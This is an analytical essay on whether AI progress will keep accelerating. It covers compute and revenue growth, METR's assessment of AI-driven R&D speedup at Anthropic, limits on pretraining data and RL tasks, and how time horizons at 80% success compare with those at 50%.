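All of these figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate with less compute. That is probably too optimistic, because researchers test new ideas by training models. The opposite extreme is to assume that algorithmic progress slows by the same factor as compute growth, in which case the horizon would stop growing if compute did. If compute grows 2× a year, it takes 12 months to double instead of 5.2, which is 2.3 times as long. Under this assumption, algorithmic efficiency and the horizon also take 2.3 times as long to double, so the horizon's doubling time becomes 9.3 months in every row.

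Going from a horizon of one working week to one working year takes 5.6 doublings. This would take a little under two years at four months per doubling, almost three years at six months, and more than four years at 9.3 months.

We can't tell from the past trend which version is right. Compute and efficiency have both risen fairly steadily, so many ways of dividing the credit between them fit that trend. We would learn more from a period in which one input slowed and the other didn't.

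Part of the recent growth may also have come from a shift that can't be repeated. Suppose reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% of a company's training compute over two years. Its compute then outgrows the company's total by a factor of 50, but afterwards it can outgrow the total by at most another factor of two. That is why *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow.

### How long companies can pay for it

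Compute can't grow fivefold a year for long. Even if its price falls by 30% a year, spending has to grow 3.5-fold a year to keep up. If a training run costs $1 billion today, its counterpart in four years would cost $150 billion. If compute only doubled each year, that run would cost just under $4 billion.

So far, revenue has kept up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025. In the part of 2026 that Todd covers, it was growing at an annual rate of 8×. More revenue pays for more compute, which should lead to better models and more revenue.

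This acceleration is partly an effect of adding the companies together. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic's about 10×. Suppose OpenAI starts with ten times Anthropic's revenue, and the two grow 3.5× and 10× a year. Their total grows 4.1× in the first year, 4.9× in the second and 6.4× in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. The total can keep accelerating this way only while Anthropic maintains its pace, and only until Anthropic makes up most of the total.

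Both money and construction time limit growth in compute, since chip factories and power plants take years to build. A company that can suddenly afford five times as much compute may not find anyone able to supply it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI's own research work could make up for slower compute growth, because better algorithms raise effective compute without a larger training run. The most detailed evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

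METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency gains and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

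METR's main public measurement is the 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

The Indian Express lists three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae reports that an earlier estimate by Anthropic, which did not include the newest internal models, was 1.7×.

Taking all its evidence together, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range of 1.3× to 3× around that estimate is a judgment, not a statistical interval. On the index alone, Bot Mutiny reports results from 1.1× to 2.9×, depending on the analysis choices.

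METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

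The timing fits this explanation, since the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. But METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the timing alone is weak evidence.

METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. If that is right, the compute slowdown in the table is not about to happen at Anthropic. But METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding also covers only a year, which is short compared with the time it takes to build a power plant.

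### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. According to Mowshowitz, the key evidence Anthropic removed included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but it means outsiders can examine the 1.9× figure and not the 80% figure, which matters more for predicting what comes next.

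Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress appeals to investors. But its safety policy requires stronger protections at a set threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches this threshold when two conditions are met: progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup.

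In August, Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor just under that, 1.97, from the company's private numbers, but METR's uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later stated in a share sale filing that it had crossed the threshold.

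### Was Anthropic just catching up?

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9× to 1.4×. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a more sceptical explanation in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The ECI's speed-up in 2024 came mostly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth rate roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, which is much the pattern we would expect if Anthropic had simply started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

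Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because the agents were not good enough yet. If agents caused the later speed-up, OpenAI's progress should also have sped up a second time, since OpenAI has similar tools. Epoch AI's public data show little sign of a second speed-up, because they follow a fairly straight line from September 2024 onward.

This argument is good on how the acceleration began but less convincing on why it has continued, because METR already accepts that other causes mattered in late 2025. Public scores also lag behind what companies have internally. If OpenAI's upcoming models show a second speed-up, a late start at Anthropic would no longer explain the pattern.

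The philosopher Toby Ord proposes another reading, which Rodriguez considers the strongest criticism of the report. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord finds that, allowing for that jump, progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well.

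The trend line on that graph rises by 29 points a year, 1.9 times the old rate of about 15. On Ord's reading, underlying growth was about 21 points a year, so the jump would account for roughly eight of the past year's 29 points. Only a few models determine the line after October 2025, so it is hard to tell a jump from a steeper slope.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. Rodriguez also mentions the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. However, public scores can confirm only that Anthropic sped up, and not whether AI was the reason.

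All these readings imply some acceleration, between about 1.4× and 2×. They differ more on whether the acceleration will continue. If the cause is a late start in reinforcement learning, Anthropic would then grow at a new, steady rate. If it is one large training run, the jump would not repeat without another. If it is mainly AI's research work, each improvement should help produce the next.

The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check. Naam finds much slower growth on OpenAI's internal research tasks. But METR notes that mathematics scores have not accelerated much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems, so the index may miss some real improvement.

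### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

If effective compute grows twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the extra growth. Let c and e be the yearly growth of compute and efficiency, measured in logarithms. The total has to rise from c + e to 2(c + e), so efficiency has to grow faster by a factor of

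(2(c + e) − c)/e = 2 + c/e

Cotra estimates this factor at about 2.5 to 3, which implies that algorithms contributed between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. The growth rates from the slowdown example, 5× for compute and 3× for efficiency, give a factor of about 3.5. Cotra then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

The next step concerns research itself, which needs both people's work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that both matter equally:

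research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, multiplying research output by 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, Cotra puts today's figure at perhaps ten times, but stresses that it could be much higher or lower.

That is a very large claim. Ten times as much labour here means that a researcher gets ten days' work done in one, not that each researcher gets nine assistants, who would need instructions and get in each other's way.

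In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff using the best internal model similarly estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Earlier estimates were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos in spring 2026, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6× in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4× at the start of the year. According to The Decoder, the median estimate for Mythos Preview in a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees was 4×, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

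The amount of code written is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since AI may write longer code or code that matters less.

Kwa (2026), lead author on METR's first time-horizon paper, argues that the figure still implies a large productivity gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive in all the standard economic models he tried. In one simple model, if coding contributes half of a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies total output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding contributes a third, output doubles. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, and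 it is hard to verify that the new code is as good as the old.

A two- or threefold gain is well short of tenfold. But Cotra's calculation is for October, by which time there were several stronger internal models, and it includes help with tasks other than coding. The gap could reflect real growth over a few months, or it could mean that AI contributed less to Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

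The answer also depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments and AI can't reduce that wait, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up of research to a factor of two. By Cotra's first step, doubling overall progress would require research to run 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which this bottleneck would prevent. METR's explanation is therefore plausible only if AI has eased the bottleneck by helping researchers run fewer, smaller or better-chosen experiments.

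### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

METR learned in interviews that researchers have so far used Claude more as an assistant than as an independent researcher, though it saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. By Anthropic's own count, Claude did about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision in August 2026, up from almost none earlier in the year.

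More automation doesn't guarantee further acceleration, because each advance also makes the next one harder to find. Suppose efficiency has just doubled in 12 months, and each doubling makes the next one twice as hard but also improves AI systems enough to triple the total amount of research labour. If labour were the only input, the next doubling would take two-thirds as long, or eight months, and the one after that a little over five. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite within three years.

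If experiments matter as much as labour, as in Cotra's model, and the compute for them stays fixed, tripling the labour multiplies research output by only √3, or about 1.73, while the problem has become twice as hard. Progress then slows even though the AI systems are just as good as before, with the next doubling taking almost 14 months and the one after that 16.

If compute grows, the outcome falls between these two. To keep the pace steady, experiment compute has to grow by a third during each doubling of efficiency, since √(3 × 4/3) = 2. If experiment compute doubles every year, it grows by a third in five months. Progress would therefore accelerate until efficiency doubled about every five months and then stay at that pace, because any faster doubling would leave too little time for new compute to arrive. If experiment compute grew fivefold a year, efficiency would eventually double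 about every two months.

Nobody knows whether AI triples research labour with each doubling of efficiency. If each doubling quadrupled labour instead, progress would hold steady even with fixed compute, and any growth in compute would make progress accelerate without limit. Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on a strong feedback loop of this kind. METR's public evidence is a single change of pace over one year, which isn't enough to determine how strong the loop is.

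## Whether training data limits progress

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Companies can buy more chips, but the amount of text people have already written is fixed. If compute keeps growing and the collection doesn't, each increase in compute should bring less improvement. Infobae reports that METR found no sign that Anthropic will run short of data in the next 12 months, though METR has little confidence in that finding.

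### How loss depends on the amount of text

Developers judge pretraining by its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the model gave 50% and 3.0 if it gave 5%. The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text.

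In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for the loss in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is from having too little text. Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

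Training compute is roughly 6 · N · D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a company has to divide its compute between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in about equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. The table starts from their model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and shows how far the loss stays above the irreducible loss as compute grows.

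| Training compute | Excess loss if text grows too | Excess loss if text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| 100× | 0.124 | 0.181 |
| 10,000× | 0.062 | 0.167 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.163 |

If the stock of training text grows, every hundredfold increase in compute halves the excess. If the stock stays fixed, the first hundredfold increase removes about a quarter of the excess, the second removes 8% of what is left, and further increases remove almost nothing.

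The severity of the limit depends on how the formula is fitted. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted it to data they reconstructed from the DeepMind paper and estimated that the excess remaining at 1.4 trillion tokens is about 0.075, less than half of what the original fit gives.

### When the text was supposed to run out

The best-known forecast is *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2022 they expected language models to exhaust high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026. They revised this in 2024 because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work as well as curated collections, and models can be trained on the same text several times. They then estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all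 of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

The 2022 date has passed without a stall, but the revised forecast is harder to check because the leading companies don't publish how much text they use. One clue comes from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心.

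At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. But companies now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" in this sense. With 100 times as many tokens per parameter, a run with the same compute would use about 180 trillion tokens, or 60% of the stock. So the frontier could be far from the data limit or fairly close to it.

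### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues measured how well this works in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using about 400 training runs with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Up to four passes through the text were almost as good as fresh text. After that the benefit faded, according to this formula:

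D′ = U · (1 + 15.4 · (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

Training on the same text four times is about as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times. By this estimate, repetition can stretch the stock of text about tenfold, but each further pass wastes more compute.

More recent work suggests that this limit depends partly on training technique. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim et al., 2025) examines how best to train when text is scarce but compute is unlimited. Weight decay, which discourages memorising by penalising large parameters, worked best at about 30 times its usual strength. By also averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, Kim and colleagues needed 5.17 times less text for the same result. They tested this on only 200 million tokens, less than a millionth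 of the estimated stock. Their scaling laws predict that the gain persists with more text, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

Companies can also choose better text. To estimate how much this has contributed, Patel and Han took a publicly known method of building and training a model and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on many combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training 44 times as efficient, or about 1.9 times per year, which is near the bottom of Epoch AI's estimated range for algorithmic progress.

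This makes a shortage of text look more serious, because the larger source of past gains would eventually run out if the stock of text were fixed. The 2019 collection had about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections drew on the whole web, an expansion a company can make only once, and some used a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

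But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, up to ten million times fewer than a run of the size McCandlish mentioned. They point out that small models benefit more from careful data selection because they have limited capacity, while large ones can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Heavy filtering also shrinks the dataset, and training dozens of times on a small, excellent dataset works worse than training on a larger, more average one. The improvements to models may also have mattered more than the factor of 3.7 suggests, since many of them allowed training runs to become larger without breaking down.

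### Text written by models, and text behind locked doors

Models can write any amount of new training text, but models trained on it may copy its mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that if each generation of a model learns mainly from the previous generation's output, rare words and unusual facts disappear first, and then quality collapses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this collapse doesn't happen if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it. Companies train their models in a way much closer to this second approach, so a general collapse is unlikely, but synthetic text may still be less useful than new human text.

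Rewriting existing text seems to work better than inventing new text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) found that training on rewritten web pages alone was no faster than training on the originals, but training on a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the total amount of text was large. In 2025, the developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 compared rewriting with repetition. A model trained on the same text ten times answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten different rewritings answered 29%.

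These results help explain why a shortage of training data has not stalled progress as early as predicted. But rewriting an article adds no new facts, so this method should also stop helping at some point. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text. They consider its limits a crucial open question, though they have no particular reason to expect a stall.

Private and licensed text adds quality more than quantity. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of about 500,000 books. At 130,000 tokens each, those books contain 65 billion tokens, or 0.02% of the estimated stock of public text. Emails and private messages would add far more, but companies can't legally use most of them. Video is also plentiful, but models probably learn more from it about the physical world than about legal analysis or programming.

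### OpenAI's record of its own losses

Outsiders had to guess whether pretraining was still improving until November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its main models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that reported them, is by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A perplexity of N means the model is as uncertain as someone guessing among N equally likely options. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and GPT-4 had one of about 0.91 (2.5). A later model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 (2.1) began to solve open problems in mathematics.

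*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At the old rate, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

The factor of seven is a little misleading because the early decline was not steady. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The pace in 2026 is about twice as fast as it was between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

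A shortage of text is not the best explanation for the long flat stretch, although it would produce the same pattern. Google was improving in the same period. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* credits Gemini 3's gains to better pretraining, which OpenAI had struggled with. Google has data that others lack, so its progress alone doesn't settle the question. But OpenAI's own losses then fell steeply without any sudden increase in the world's supply of text.

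In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits OpenAI's account, which attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. If gw is right, some of the progress in 2026 was catching up, and the pace should slow again.

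Part of the flat stretch may also be a measurement artifact. GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens under GPT-4's system and 95 under GPT-4o's. A model that predicts the whole passage equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token under the new system, so a flat line would hide a real improvement. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

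The test text is a further limitation, because it comes from OpenAI's own software. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous things companies adjust. A larger share could lower the loss on this test without making the model better at predicting anything else. Still, OpenAI is no longer the only company to report progress. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and they also fall over time. According to 机器之心, an unreleased model from November has a loss well below those of its predecessors.

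We also can't convert a fall in loss into a rate of progress without knowing the floor, E, which OpenAI says it doesn't know for its test. If the exponents from the DeepMind formula apply, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 3 times as much effective compute with a floor of zero, but about 75 times as much with a floor of 0.6. Not knowing the floor would also make a future flattening hard to interpret, since it could mean that the text had run out or that the model was approaching perfect prediction.

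### What improved while the loss stood still

Benchmark scores kept rising during OpenAI's flat stretch, which is the clearest evidence that training text has not limited measured progress so far. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives the figures from Kaplan's comparison of losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
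|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at nearly equal loss.

Reinforcement learning (RL) and the longer reasoning it makes useful account for much of the difference. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. The ECI's speed-up, which Epoch AI dates to April 2024, therefore came while OpenAI's text prediction was barely improving. Better pretraining might have made progress even faster in those years, but a shortage of text can't have been a bottleneck that made other improvements useless.

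### From a shortage of text to a shortage of tasks

RL needs tasks of suitable difficulty and a reliable way to score attempts at them, rather than text to imitate. Most RL on reasoning uses verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly, such as code that must pass tests or mathematics problems with known answers.

Each attempt provides very little information. If a model passes half of its attempts at a task, the result of one attempt provides one bit. At a pass rate of 10% the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. By contrast, at GPT-4's loss, a million tokens of ordinary text contain about 1.3 million bits that the model did not predict. A long attempt at a programming task can also use a million tokens, but it produces only a single pass or fail. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that the move to RL reduced the information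 a model could learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

Some bits of information are more useful to a model than others. Most of what a model fails to predict in ordinary text is trivia, such as which name a programmer chose for a variable, while a passing result shows that a whole approach worked. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much models can learn from such sparse feedback. Developers can also score intermediate steps, which gives more than one bit per attempt. Ord's calculation is better evidence that RL takes a lot of compute than that it will stop working.

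His second analysis, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), examines the cost of RL training. In charts OpenAI published for o1, raising a score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much compute if the model reasoned for longer, but about 10,000 times as much if the extra compute went into RL training. If a company still spends only 1% as much on RL as on pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises its total training cost by 9%. If it spends equal amounts on both, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

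However, those charts describe one early model, and the returns depend on the training method. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to compare training methods in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Scores on a fixed set of problems followed an S-curve as compute increased, but some methods levelled off at a higher score than others, so better methods can raise the limit. Percentage scores also have to level off because they can't exceed 100%, so the S-curve doesn't show that ability would stop growing on harder problems.

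The forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that if the boost from RL ended soon, it would move the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year. GPT-6 Astra has since come in about 18 months ahead of METR's original trend line. RL may not explain all of this lead, because pretraining also improved sharply in 2026.

### What a good task costs

AI companies already pay heavily for training tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on RL environments, the simulated workplaces where models practise. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to an FAQ Epoch AI published in January 2026. At $1,000 each, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, which is plenty if each takes an expert about a day to write.

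Longer tasks are likely to cost more to build. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and takes as long to build a task and its scoring program as to do the task. A ten-hour task then costs $1,000 and a one-month task costs $16,700, so the same $1 billion buys only 60,000 one-month tasks. If developers want tasks to keep up with a time horizon that grows tenfold a year, the price per task also grows tenfold a year. By comparison, AI companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025.

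AI can lower the cost of producing training tasks by writing them itself, and some long tasks are easy to score. Making a program run faster may take weeks, but a computer can measure the result in minutes. Mathematicians can state a problem in a line and use software to check a formal proof. In fields like these, the supply of tasks could keep up with demand for a long time.

Time is a harder limit to overcome. If each attempt takes ten minutes, a model can complete almost 13,000 rounds of attempting and learning in 90 days. If each takes a day, it can complete only 90. Running more attempts in parallel makes each round more informative but doesn't add rounds. The problem is worst for work whose quality becomes clear only after months, such as choosing a research direction or planning a product, because companies don't have many scored examples of this work and can't produce them quickly.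 Data is more likely to slow progress on this kind of work than on coding or mathematics, and the benchmarks used to show exponential trends hardly measure it.

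## Reliability: what happens when 50% success is not enough

Even in coding and mathematics, where training tasks are easiest to score, the headline time horizons measure the length of task that a model completes only half the time. Gary Marcus made this his main objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours was alarming people on social media. Some said the model had "broken" METR's chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus accepts this at the 50% level, but says there is plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and more at 95%. He adds that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

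He is right about the missing data. He also says a graph with a 50% success threshold doesn't address reliable performance at all, but that is too strong if horizons at 50% and at higher success rates rise together. We can partly test whether they do.

### Horizons at 80% success

METR also publishes 80% horizons, but it doesn't run separate tests for them. In the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a METR researcher explains that the 80% horizon is the point where the fitted success curve crosses 80%, and that it began as an afterthought.

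The table's figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo, those for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite come from The Decoder, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon comes from Naam. The Opus 4.6 row gives METR's first estimates, before the March 2026 correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
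| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old suite | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new suite | 320 minutes | 42 minutes | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours | at least 4 |

Witkin notes that METR's chart of time horizons at 80% success climbs at a similar rate to the 50% chart, but at a much lower level. For about a year, though, the 80% horizon grew more slowly. On the old suite, Opus 4.5's horizon was more than twice GPT-5's at 50% success but only two minutes longer at 80%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than tenfold, while the 80% horizon grew only about fourfold.

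Mythos Preview then closed most of the gap. Its 80% horizon is 16 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and its 50% horizon is at least 16 times as long, possibly much longer. Some of the jump may come from METR's change to its modelling in March.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, and METR's update put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, presumably at 50% success. The best available guess for its 80% horizon is about nine hours, which Naam gets by converting ECI scores into horizons. The ratio between the two horizons would then be 4.4, close to that of older models, but the nine-hour figure is inferred from other benchmarks, not measured on METR's tasks.

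The term "80%" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the task length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, or the length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks. Suppose half the tasks of some length are two units of log-odds easier than average and half are two units harder. A model that solves the average task 80% of the time then solves the easy ones 97% of the time and the hard ones 35% of the time, or 66% overall. The two definitions agree at 50%, because the model then solves the easy tasks 88% of the time and the hard ones 12% of the time, which averages to 50%.

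For Opus 4.5 on the new suite, the reanalysis estimates an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes for the average task and about 5 minutes for a random one, compared with METR's 42 minutes. The random-task figure is the one that matters to a user, but 5 minutes is probably too low. A statistician who works with METR suspects that the reanalysis counts errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The statistician's own model also defines the horizon for a random task, among those that people have actually been timed on, and gives about twice METR's figure for recent models. So even at 80%, a model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of several.

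### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how reliability falls with length in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

p(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Here T50 is the 50% horizon. A task twice as long has the square of the success rate, so a model that succeeds half the time at one hour succeeds a quarter of the time at two. Solving for the length at which success equals p gives

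Tp = T50 · log2(1/p)

The third column of the table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column assumes that all the horizons double every 3.6 months and shows how long after the 50% horizon each stricter one reaches the same length.

| Required success | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 40-hour horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 13 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.15 | 6 hours | 10 months |
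| 95% | 0.07 | 3 hours | 14 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes | 34 months |

On this model reliability isn't a separate problem. Anyone who needs 99% gets today's headline figure in a little under two years.

The assumption makes sense if a long task is a chain of small steps and any one of them can ruin the result. It fails if agents notice and repair their mistakes, or if they get confused as a long job goes on.

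### Claude Opus 4.5 on two curves

The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fairly close to METR's figure of 15. For Opus 4.5 on the old suite, it predicts 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure of 27.

METR's success curve has an adjustable slope, so it can fit both of Opus 4.5's time horizons, 27 minutes at 80% success and 289 minutes at 50%. Between those points, the log-odds of success fall by 1.39 over 3.4 doublings of task length, or about 0.4 per doubling. The table compares the two curves.

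| Human time | Constant failure rate | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.8% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |
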